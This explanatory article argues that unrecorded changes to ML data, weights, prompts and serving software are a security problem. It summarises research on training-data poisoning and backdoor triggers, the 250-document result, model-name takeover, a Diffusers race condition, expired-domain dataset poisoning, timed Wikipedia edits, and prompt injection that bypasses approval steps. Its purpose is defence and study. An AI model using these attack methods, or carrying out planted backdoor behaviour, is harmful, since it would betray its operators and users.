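# Unrecorded changes to machine-learning models and pipelines as a security problem

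## How a model is made, and the argument for recording every change

An unrecorded change to a machine-learning system is an alteration to its data, model or surrounding software that leaves no record of what changed, when and by whom. In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Most current AI systems, including chatbots, are built this way. A change to the examples can therefore alter how a system behaves even if nobody has touched the application's code. Some security researchers and software engineers argue that this makes record-keeping a security matter, because without a history of what went into a model, a flaw in it may be impossible to find, trace to a cause or remove.

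### From collected data to a running model

Suppose an online retailer wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about deliveries and refunds. Almost no firm of this kind can afford to train a large model from scratch, so the retailer downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the model file for others to run and modify. The steps that lead from collected data to a running model form a pipeline, and any stored input or output of a step is an artifact. The first steps of the retailer's pipeline were therefore carried out by another company.

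The base model's developer first collects text, much of it from the public web. The resulting artifact is a raw document collection, ideally with a record of where and when each part was collected. Cleaning software then removes duplicates, spam and broken pages, and a tokenizer splits the remaining text into the short units that the model will read. This produces a cleaned dataset and a tokenizer file. The cleaning rules are also artifacts, since different rules would produce a different dataset from the same web pages.

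Training turns the dataset into weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that the model uses to multiply and combine its input to produce an output. The weights start out random. The training program feeds in some text, measures how badly the model predicts the next unit, and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times. Engineers call a saved copy of the weights a checkpoint.

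The retailer now runs its own, smaller pipeline. It gathers old support conversations, removes customers' names, perhaps pays a contractor to mark the good answers, and ends up with a few thousand examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small, specialised dataset like this one. It produces either a complete new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that the software combines with the base model. The best-known method for making adapters is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that an adapter needs the exact base checkpoint it was trained on, and that no standard dependency file enforces this match.

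Conversion reduces the computing resources needed to run the model. It is usually done by quantization, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding changes the model's outputs somewhat, but Cesarano and Monperrus observe that the converted file often has the same name as the original.

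The retailer then puts the converted file into a registry, a store of model versions such as the Hugging Face Hub. This creates a new artifact, a registry entry, which contains the file, a version label, some description and, if the retailer is careful, a digest. A digest is a short string of characters that a cryptographic hash function computes from the whole file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the digest, for all practical purposes, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same digest. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the digest to check that it is the file the retailer stored. A matching digest does not show how the retailer, or the developer before it, made the file.

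Serving is the last step. An engineer packs the serving program and its supporting software into a container image, writes a configuration file, and adds a prompt template, which holds the instructions sent with every customer's question. A filter may also block unsuitable replies. The chatbot's conversation logs are artifacts too, and they often become training data for the next version, so the pipeline runs in a loop.

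A machine-learning pipeline relies on a great deal of other people's software. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference system of 48 open-source projects, with at least one for each role in the pipeline, and traced their dependencies. They counted 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. Dependencies added nearly four lines for every line in the projects that an operator would deliberately choose.

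### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. This can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger that the attacker knows. For instance, the retailer's chatbot might answer most customers properly but approve any refund for anyone who types a particular odd phrase.

An attacker may need only a few hundred documents to poison a large language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although those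 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The poisoned models wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. Researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training set, which for the largest models would be an enormous quantity of text.

The researchers chose gibberish, a fairly harmless goal, because it is easy to measure during training. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model of about the size a retailer might pick, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. The researchers add that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though how practical this would be is less well studied than the poisoning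 of web pages.

A small dataset can have wide effects even when nobody intends harm. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exercises whose answers contained security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also gave malicious or unethical answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions, most of them unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. The wider effect did not appear when the researchers kept the insecure answers but had the user in each exercise ask for insecure code, for example for teaching. A note that listed only "6,000 coding examples" would not distinguish the two datasets.

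### The contrast with ordinary software

In ordinary software, a flaw usually sits in source code that people can read. If a programmer forgot to check the length of an input, for example, a colleague can fix the mistake by correcting a few lines. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022) describes how such fixes are distributed. The vendor publishes the fix as a patch, together with its digest. Security teams look up which version each of their machines runs, install the patch where it is missing, and use the digest to check that nobody has tampered with the patch.

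Little of this applies to a trained model. Data shapes the model's behaviour, so there is rarely a faulty line of code to correct. When OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3, its large 2020 model, it judged the bug not serious enough to justify correcting the dataset and retraining, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. Version numbers are also less useful. If a thousand firms have each fine-tuned the same base model, a flaw in one firm's copy may be absent from another's. Lohn and Hoffman conclude that this makes it harder to tell who is vulnerable and to confirm that a repair has worked. They acknowledge that fixes outside machine learning can also be slow and costly, as they were for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

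Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish two kinds of artifact. Scripts, prompt templates and container images are symbolic, meaning a person can read them, compare two versions line by line, or rebuild them from source. Weights and everything derived from them are trained, and no one can work out their behaviour by reading them. For the retailer, a version-control system, which programmers use to record every edit to source code, therefore covers only the part of the chatbot that was already easy to inspect.

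### Where the idea comes from

Engineers complained about untracked changes before security researchers did. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, describes why these systems cost so much to maintain. It names one cause the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes all its inputs together, so a shift in one can alter the weight the model gives to all the others. Changes to training settings, sampling methods and data selection can have similarly wide effects. In one example, a model has learned to allow for an error in an input signal that another team produces. When that team corrects the signal without telling anyone, the model gets worse. The paper's remedies include keeping frozen, versioned copies of such signals and reviewing configuration files as carefully as code. It is concerned with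 wasted effort and unreliable products, and hardly mentions attackers.

In January 2020, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a small research group, brought the issue into security with *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*. They divided a generic system into nine components and listed 78 risks, ranking reproducibility seventh in their top ten. They were mainly concerned that sloppy reporting leads to overconfidence in systems whose results nobody can repeat, so the ranking lends the later argument for recording every change less support than it may seem to. They come closer to that argument elsewhere in the list, where they advise developers to keep datasets under version control and say that a hard-to-detect change to hyperparameters (the settings of the training program, such as how far it moves the weights at each step)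 would make an ideal attack for an insider. In a later analysis of large language models, McGraw counted 81 risks and attributed 23 of them to the base model being a black box to those who build on it.

By 2025 the idea had reached industry guidance. Security specialists traditionally protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MLOps Overview* (2025) added a fourth property, traceability, for data, software and models, and listed unauthorized model modification and insufficient logging as threats. The Alliance is an industry body and its document is an introduction without recommendations, so the addition shows little more than that practitioners had taken up the concern. Cesarano and Monperrus have since defined the term more strictly. They call an artifact traceable if one can list and verify everything that went into it and everything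 later made from it.

*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer reason to care about origins. The researchers instructed one model to favour owls, had it write only sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on those numbers. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Undesirable behaviour passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. They infer that safety evaluations may have to cover where models and data come from as well as how models behave. The scope of the finding is disputed. The effect occurred only when both models had the same or a closely matched starting point, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, one method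 of fine-tuning. That paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how the fine-tuning service behind some of the original results works.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, these strands give an argument that nobody quoted here sets out in exactly this form:

1. A change anywhere in the pipeline can introduce a vulnerability.
2. Examining the finished model does not reliably reveal the vulnerability.
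3. Finding it, tracing it and removing it therefore depend on a record of changes.
4. Such records are often missing or untrustworthy.

Therefore vulnerabilities persist in models that people use.

The first premise is that weaknesses can enter at any stage of development. Chen and Babar (2022) hold the same view in *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems*, a survey of 141 papers. One example per stage would be enough to establish the premise. It would lose most of its practical importance, though, if the danger were concentrated in two or three steps, because a developer could then record those and neglect the rest. McGraw and colleagues thought in 2020 that data carried far more risk than the learning algorithm. Evidence that later steps tend to remove earlier damage would also count against the premise.

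The second premise depends almost entirely on the word "reliably". Souly and colleagues note that ordinary evaluation can miss a backdoor, and in their fine-tuning experiment, phrases that resembled the trigger did not activate the backdoor. Weakening the premise would require an inspection method that finds hidden behaviour without being given the trigger, rarely flags clean models, and still works after attackers have studied it.

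Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2 alone. Even if inspection fails, records may fail too, because a complete list of training documents may include the 250 poisoned ones without marking them as poisoned. It may also be possible to remove a flaw without knowing its cause. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, for example, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Cases of either kind would be evidence against the premise. The premise also covers finding, tracing and removing flaws together, and it could well hold for one of these tasks and fail for another.

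Surveys and audits can test the fourth premise. Cesarano and Monperrus report that current tools capture only part of a model's ancestry, and they cite earlier research that found the origin information on Hugging Face widely incomplete and rarely signed. But a developer may keep thorough records and withhold them for commercial or legal reasons, so gaps in public records are weak evidence of gaps in internal ones. The most direct evidence against the premise would be an audit that found a company's internal records matched what its engineers had done.

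The conclusion is harder to test than any of the premises, because flaws that nobody can find can't be counted. The Cloud Security Alliance, in *The Hidden Security Threats Lurking in Your Machine Learning Pipeline* (2025), warns that poisoning may become apparent only months or years later, when attribution is nearly impossible, but it offers no cases. In the experiments on poisoning, researchers planted the flaws themselves, so the results show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone has done it. Evidence that flaws persist would also not establish how much harm they do. Lohn and Hoffman judged in 2022 that attacks on machine-learning systems were brittle and often failed outside the laboratory. If that is still true of backdoors, many could persist without much consequence.

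## What counts as a change, and what makes it unrecorded

The first premise of the argument is that a change anywhere in the pipeline can introduce a vulnerability. Testing this premise requires a standard for whether a model has stayed the same, and people use at least three. Two models may have the same name, such as the label under which a registry stores them or a company sells access to them. They may have the same bytes, so that their files have the same digest. Or they may have the same behaviour, so that they respond alike to every input. The retailer with the chatbot cares about behaviour but requests a model from the registry by name, which guarantees very little about how the model will behave.

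### Behaviour depends on more than the weights

Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the best description of a chatbot's behaviour is the probability it gives to each possible reply. For a conversation x and a reply y, one can write this probability as

p(y | x) = f(x, y; W, T, C, S, D, R)

where

- W is the weights;
- T is the tokenizer;
- C is the chat template, which adds markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends;
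- S is the system prompt, meaning the operator's standing instructions (the retailer keeps these in its prompt template);
- D is the decoding settings, which govern how the program picks each token, or unit of text, from the probabilities that the model computes;
- R is the serving software, together with the hardware it runs on.

Strictly, two systems behave the same only if they give every reply y the same probability p for every conversation x. Nobody can try every conversation, so testers compare samples of replies and get a statistical answer. A digest of the weights file identifies only the weights, W. The tokenizer, template, prompt and settings are small files, and an operator can compute digests for them too. The serving software is harder to cover this way, because its results can depend on conditions that no file contains, such as how many requests a server is processing together.

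A change to S alone can dramatically alter a model's behavior. On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users had asked about things like a baseball player's salary history, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI blamed an edit to the system prompt. If that was the only edit, a digest of Grok's weights would have been the same before and after.

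Anthropic had a subtler problem with R in August and September 2025. It serves its Claude models on three kinds of chip, so one model name can refer to several systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults, including a routing error that sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long conversations, which made the replies worse. Another was a misconfiguration on one kind of chip that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a word of Thai.

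The remaining fault affected how Claude models choose tokens. The serving program ranks the candidate tokens and considers only the most likely. In December 2024 engineers found that the most probable token sometimes dropped out because parts of the calculation ran at different numerical precision, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a different bug in a fast but approximate ranking method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour even depended on whether debugging tools were switched on.

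A name can also start referring to different bytes. On the Hugging Face Hub, a model's full name consists of its author's name and a title. If an author deletes their account, anyone can register the abandoned name and upload something else under the old title. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, tried this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both still offered models from deleted authors. Each service deployed the researchers' substitute, which gave them access to the environment it ran in. They also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names open to the same takeover. Google has since begun scanning daily for orphaned models.

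The substitution is hardest to spot after a model changes owners. When an author transfers a model to another account, the hub redirects requests for the old name, so users' software keeps working. If the author then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirect breaks and users receive the stranger's files, with no interruption to warn them.

A repository's name can refer to two versions even during a single download. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image-generating models, used to check a repository for custom code in one request and fetch the remaining files in another. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) put the gap between the requests at about 0.3 seconds. Someone who controlled the repository could change it during that gap to make unapproved code run on the user's machine, then change it back. OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), an entry in a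 public vulnerability database, rates the flaw as high severity and lists it as fixed in version 0.38.0. The flaw affected only uncached first downloads, but the library itself is downloaded roughly seven million times a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*.

Datasets have a similar weakness. Publishers often release large image collections as lists of web addresses with captions, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, and each user downloads the images separately. By then an address may lead to something else, particularly if the site's domain name has expired and someone else has bought it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections.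 For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they examined. The list would stay the same, so its digest would still match even though the training data had changed.

A file's bytes can also change without any important change to its content. When a website resizes a photograph, the digest changes, but a model would presumably learn much the same from either copy. Quantizing a model is an intermediate case, because it also changes the model's behaviour slightly.

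### Unrecorded, unauthorized, undisclosed and unnoticed

People who complain of a "silent" change may mean that it is unrecorded (as defined earlier), unauthorized, undisclosed or unnoticed. A change is unauthorized if the person who made it lacked the permission that the organisation's rules require, undisclosed if nobody tells the users, and unnoticed if the people responsible for the system do not realise that it, or its behaviour, has changed. None of these four properties implies any of the others.

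| Case | Unrecorded? | Unauthorized? | Undisclosed to users? | Unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok prompt edit | No, at least as regards the time | Yes | Yes, until xAI's statement within two days | At first by xAI, but users saw the effects within hours |
| Claude serving faults | No | No | Yes, until September | Engineers knew of the changes but at first missed their effects |
| Images behind a list of web addresses | Yes, in most cases | Usually not, since a site's owner may edit it | Yes | Yes, unless users compare digests |
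| Re-registered model name | Partly: the hub has the new files' history, but the user's code shows no change | Not under the hub's rules | Yes | Often |
| Diffusers race condition | Possibly, if the owner erases the edit | The owner may edit the repository, but the user has not approved the code | Yes | Probably |

The Grok edit was unauthorized but seems to have been recorded. In the statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that the edit was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and that someone had circumvented its review process for prompts. Review failed to stop the edit, but xAI apparently had a record that helped to explain it afterwards. The company did not name the editor or give the wording of the edit, and heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* adds that it did not explain how the edit had at first gone unnoticed. Even when a company has a record of a change, the change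 may therefore be unrecorded for practical purposes to everyone else.

In February 2025, according to Engadget, an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change when Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Knowing that cause did not prevent the May incident, after which xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders can now see edits to the prompts, if the published text is what the servers use.

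Asking a chatbot whether it was changed is no substitute for a record, because it generates its answer in the same way as any other text. When CNBC asked Grok whether anyone had programmed it to promote the claims, it answered no, but a later reply quoted by VentureBeat blamed a "rogue employee".

The Claude faults are almost the reverse of the Grok case. The changes behind them were ordinary, approved engineering work that Anthropic could later date to particular days in August, but staff missed their effect. Users began to complain early that month, while the company's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic posted updates on its status page in September (*Model output quality*, 2025) and published the full explanation on 17 September, six weeks after the routing error began.

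When an image changes in a dataset distributed as a list of web addresses, it is hard to say that anyone has broken a rule. Carlini and colleagues assume that everyone who maintains, distributes or downloads the dataset is honest, and a person who buys an expired domain is allowed to put any picture there. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted digests for their images. A digest would expose an altered image, but the change would still be largely unrecorded because the digest would not show when it happened or who made it.

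Noticing and reversing a change may not be enough either. Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, where editors typically undo vandalism within minutes. Training data from Wikipedia usually comes from a periodic snapshot, and the snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before the program copies it. Editors would soon restore the article, but the snapshot would keep the attacker's version.

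In cases like re-registered names and the Diffusers flaw, the useful record for a later investigator is the digest of the files that the user's machine loaded, taken at the time of loading. A repository on the hub has an edit history, but its owner partly controls it. Discussing a similar flaw in another Hugging Face library, Zaban and Shani point out that an owner could reverse a malicious edit and then remove it from the history, so that someone who inspected the repository the next day would find nothing wrong. Like Saraf and Balassiano, they advise users to pin a model, which means requesting one exact revision instead of whatever the name currently refers to.

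### How small a harmful change can be

The best evidence that a harmful change can be tiny still comes from experiments by Souly and colleagues, in which 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor at every model size. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the experiments together. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The 250 documents totaled about 420,000 tokens, out of 260 billion in the largest model's training set. To test whether clean text would weaken the attack, the researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, so the larger models' training sets contained far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount.

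They measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. For a text of N tokens, the standard definition is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

where the sum runs over all the tokens. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is, on average, as hard to guess as one of 50 equally likely options. The researchers had the models continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger. They judged that a rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and with 250 documents the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every size. The number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, also decided whether a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, took hold.

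Two gaps remain between this result and a practical attack. The study did not test whether its backdoors would survive the further training that developers give a chatbot after pretraining, the long first phase on web text. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training set. Anthropic argues in its summary of the study that this access has always been the attacker's main constraint, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer.

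Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) narrow both gaps in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, which simulates what would happen to comments planted on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. A planted comment survived the page's conversion to plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that developers use to select training data. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final dataset would have to target about 190,000 pages (the researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million). They consider this feasible with automated commenting, though it is much more work than "250 documents" suggests. They ruled out online advertisements as a route because the extracted text does not include their content.

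Filters on training data offer little protection. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined tools that feed junk to the programs that collect training data, and reproduced several of the usual filtering pipelines. Published poisoning attacks passed about as often as clean text. One filter kept 93.6% of the code from the tool Poison Fountain, although an audit found defects in about two-thirds of the samples checked. The paper also reports that FineWeb, a public training dataset, contains a page generated by one of the tools. It concludes that developers need to check either whether content is correct or where it came from.

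Results are mixed on whether a backdoor survives further training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, then trained the models on clean data to act as agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal it. But with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model took the harmful action on only 1.4% of prompts containing the trigger, even with 32 attempts at each. This figure comes from a single training run.

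Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. They planted a preference for one company over a rival, and after further training the smallest model retained about 40% of the effect, while the larger ones retained under 15%. The planted behaviours and the training methods differed, so it is unclear whether larger models are generally more at risk. It is well established that a few hundred documents can alter a model fresh from pretraining, but there is much less evidence that so few would noticeably affect the finished product.

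Together with the five cases, these experiments support the first premise at several points in the pipeline: data collection, the registry, the download, the prompt and the serving software. This suggests that it isn't safe for a developer to watch only two or three steps. But the cases differ in their relevance to security. The Claude faults made answers worse without giving an attacker any control, and researchers, rather than attackers, demonstrated the danger in the registry and dataset cases.

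### Whether every change needs recording

Most changes to a working system do no harm, so recording all of them may be excessive. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that digest checks also reject harmless edits, such as cropping or re-encoding an image. Staff who see mostly false alarms are likely to start ignoring alarms.

Nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes are harmless. On 29 August 2025 Anthropic's engineers adjusted how they spread requests across servers, which the company describes as "a routine load balancing change". They did not touch any model, prompt or decoding setting, so anyone listing the changes worth recording would probably have left this one out. But it sent many more short conversations to the wrong servers. The routing error had originally affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, and two days after the change it affected 16% in the worst hour. While the error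 lasted, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

The objection is also stronger against reviewing every change than against recording it. Review takes an expert's time, whereas software can record the digest, the time and the account responsible. A firm could therefore record every change and review only a few. To recover earlier versions, it would also have to keep the old contents, because a digest shows only that a file has changed. Publishers release lists of addresses because of storage, privacy and copyright problems, and an archive of what those addresses once contained would raise the same problems. Privacy also limits the use of conversation logs. Anthropic says its privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults.

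A complete log may still be of little help if nobody can connect its entries with what users experience. Complaints about Claude surged on the day of the load balancing change, but the engineers did not immediately link the two. Anthropic later announced more sensitive evaluations, continuous testing of the live systems and better debugging tools, but did not announce that it would keep more records of changes.

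## What makes a vulnerability unidentifiable

A vulnerability is unidentifiable if a security team lacks the history it needs to answer one or more of four questions: whether the flaw exists, which change caused it, which versions and derivatives of the model share it, and whether a fix removed it. For example, if a customer reports that a retailer's support chatbot approves any refund for anyone who types a particular odd phrase, the retailer's security team has to answer all four.

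### Four questions for a security team

To confirm the flaw, the team needs a statement of when the chatbot may approve a refund, the conversation itself, and a record of the weights, prompt and settings that produced the reply. If an engineer tries the phrase and nothing happens, the customer may have been mistaken, the flaw may appear only some of the time, or the retailer may have since replaced the version that had it. Without the record, the team cannot tell which explanation is right.

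To find the cause, the team needs the earlier versions as well as a list of changes. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine a system whose answers get worse over two weeks in which its operators re-index the documents it consults, tighten a filter and edit the system prompt. Response times and error rates stay normal, so the operators can't tell which of the three changes is responsible. If they kept the old versions, they can run all eight combinations of old and new and see which ones give bad answers. If they overwrote the old prompt, they can run only four. For the retailer, the cause may also lie in the base model's training data, and only the developer could have a record of that.

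The same flaw may be in other files. The retailer may have quantized the model for a cheaper server, shared its adapter with a sister company, and trained the next version on the chatbot's own conversations. To find these derivatives, the team needs a record of everything made from each artifact, including files the retailer no longer controls. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It recommended withdrawing the models trained on the collection where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could automate this because no software connected the dataset to its derivatives.

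After a fix, the team has to show that the flaw is gone from every copy in use. It needs the digests of the files that were running before and after, and a test that used to fail. Suppose the flaw appears in a fraction p of conversations. If the fix did not work, the chance that n test conversations nevertheless all come out clean is

(1 − p)^n

If the flaw appears in 1 in 1,000 conversations, the chance that testing misses it falls below 5% only after about 3,000 conversations. This calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble the ones in which the flaw appears, but ordinary conversations almost never contain a backdoor's trigger. If the retailer has deleted the complaint and nobody remembers the trigger phrase, no realistic number of ordinary tests will show that the fix worked.

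### When better records would not help

Many flaws are unidentified only because nobody has examined the existing logs and old versions. In other cases, the developer has the records but will not share them, so the flaw is unidentifiable for the retailer but not for the developer.

A flaw can also become unidentifiable when someone deletes the record of a training run. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a programmer can in principle regenerate a software build's log by repeating the build, but repeating a training run produces different weights. The record made during training is therefore the only authoritative account of how the model was made.

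Even a perfect record of changes would not help with some flaws. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) discusses one that the CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that handles vulnerability reports, had described in a public note. If a developer trains a classifier by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step, an attacker can craft inputs that make it give the wrong answer. No particular change introduced this flaw, every model trained this way has it, and there is no complete fix. Lohn and Hoffman describe the winning entry in a competition to fix the problem in image classifiers. It needed additional training on over a billion images and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, yet altered images still fooled it more than half the time.

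Other cases are intermediate, such as the model that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code. A good record would lead an investigator to that dataset, but perhaps no single example in it caused the model's malicious replies.

### Matching software flaws to versions

For ordinary software, security teams can usually look up which versions have a known flaw. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier. An approved organisation, often the product's maker, decides whether a report describes a real vulnerability and, if so, publishes a record of it. Databases then link the identifier to a package name and a range of affected versions, as *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) explains.

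CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the code-hosting product GitLab, is a typical example. According to GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, it affects three ranges of versions:

- from 16.0 up to, but not including, 17.6.5;
- from 17.7 up to, but not including, 17.7.4;
- from 17.8 up to, but not including, 17.8.2.

An administrator running version 17.7.2 can see at once that it is affected and that 17.7.4 is not, without understanding the flaw or trying it out. Scanning software makes the same comparison for thousands of machines.

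The GitLab flaw involves a language model. An attacker could extract a private document by prompt injection, that is, by hiding instructions in text the model will read. The identifier still works well because the flaw is in a product with ordinary version numbers. The same is true of an August 2026 flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools that let a crafted prompt bypass a human approval step and run code. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists versions before 0.8.5 as affected and advises users to upgrade.

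A flaw without an identifier may receive no attention. Spring and colleagues note that when US government rules require agencies to patch "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE identifier.

The matching is far from perfect even for conventional software, and models make it harder. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants complained that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in a component to the products that contain it.

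### Why models fit the scheme badly

A version range only works if versions have an order. If a flaw entered at version a and the maker fixed it at version b, then version v is affected when a ≤ v < b. Model revisions on the Hugging Face Hub have identifiers that look like digests, so comparing two identifiers doesn't show which revision is newer. The repository's history gives the order, but only within that repository. If two firms fine-tune the same base model on different data, neither of the resulting models is an earlier version of the other.

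A model can also have several parents. Suppose the retailer merges its support model with another firm's model that writes better Dutch. In the simplest method, the merging program takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

W_merged = α W_support + (1 − α) W_Dutch

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Training plays no part in this step, and the result may have a flaw from either parent, both or neither. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs, also creates two lines of descent, one from the larger model and one from the dataset of outputs. To trace a flaw backwards, the team has to follow every line.

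Cesarano and Monperrus contrast this with conventional software, where they say each artifact has a single parent. That seems too strong, since most programs combine many libraries. But each library normally remains a separate component with its own name and version, so a scanner can look for it. After a merge, no part of the weights file corresponds to one parent alone.

A model's flaw may also be a matter of degree. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a reporting system for AI flaws, observes that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states. If the base model wrongly approves 2% of refund requests and the retailer's version approves 0.1%, it is unclear whether the retailer's version still has the vulnerability until someone sets a threshold. Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could serve as the security policy that a flaw violates, but add that analysts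 find such policies hard to reason about.

As an alternative to relying on version numbers, Lohn and Hoffman recommend that people who disclose a flaw in a model include a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration of the attack that users can try on their own copies. If this worked reliably, the retailer could find out whether its chatbot was affected without knowing the model's ancestry. But such exploits are brittle, so a failed attempt on a fine-tuned copy might mean that the copy is safe, or only that the attack needs adjusting.

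### Identifiers for flaws in models

In a thought experiment, Spring and colleagues assigned CVE identifiers to flaws in machine learning. They first considered giving one to an algorithm, with the gradient descent flaw as their example. The flaw seemed to qualify under the rules of the time, and because no one knows a secure way to use the algorithm, a single identifier would cover every product that relies on it. The flaw would score 10 out of 10 on the usual severity scale. Several analysts at the CERT Coordination Center nevertheless preferred to call it a general weakness, since nobody owns the algorithm and there is no fix to install.

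They then considered identifiers for particular trained models. Their example was a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two well-known programs that detect people in images. An identifier for a specific model allows more specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, which a printed pattern is less likely to fool. But other programmers had reimplemented and retrained these detectors many times, and the researchers expected the copies and derivatives to be hard to track. Every model would also have open identifiers from the day of its release, because attackers who know a model's defences can get past them. The paper makes no strong recommendation either way.

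The flaws would also be hard to count. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) advise assigners to consider whether flaws are independently fixable when deciding how many there are. Retraining a base model does not change the copies that customers have already fine-tuned. A flaw shared by a thousand copies might therefore count as one vulnerability, because it has a single cause, or as a thousand, because each copy needs its own repair.

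NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning identifiers to models in most cases. It says that supposed flaws in models are usually flaws in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, or statistical behaviour common to all models. A security team could not act on an identifier for statistical behaviour. NVIDIA makes one exception, for weights that contain a deliberately planted backdoor, because these are a specific file that people can track. Even then, it thinks checking the origin of data and models is often the better remedy.

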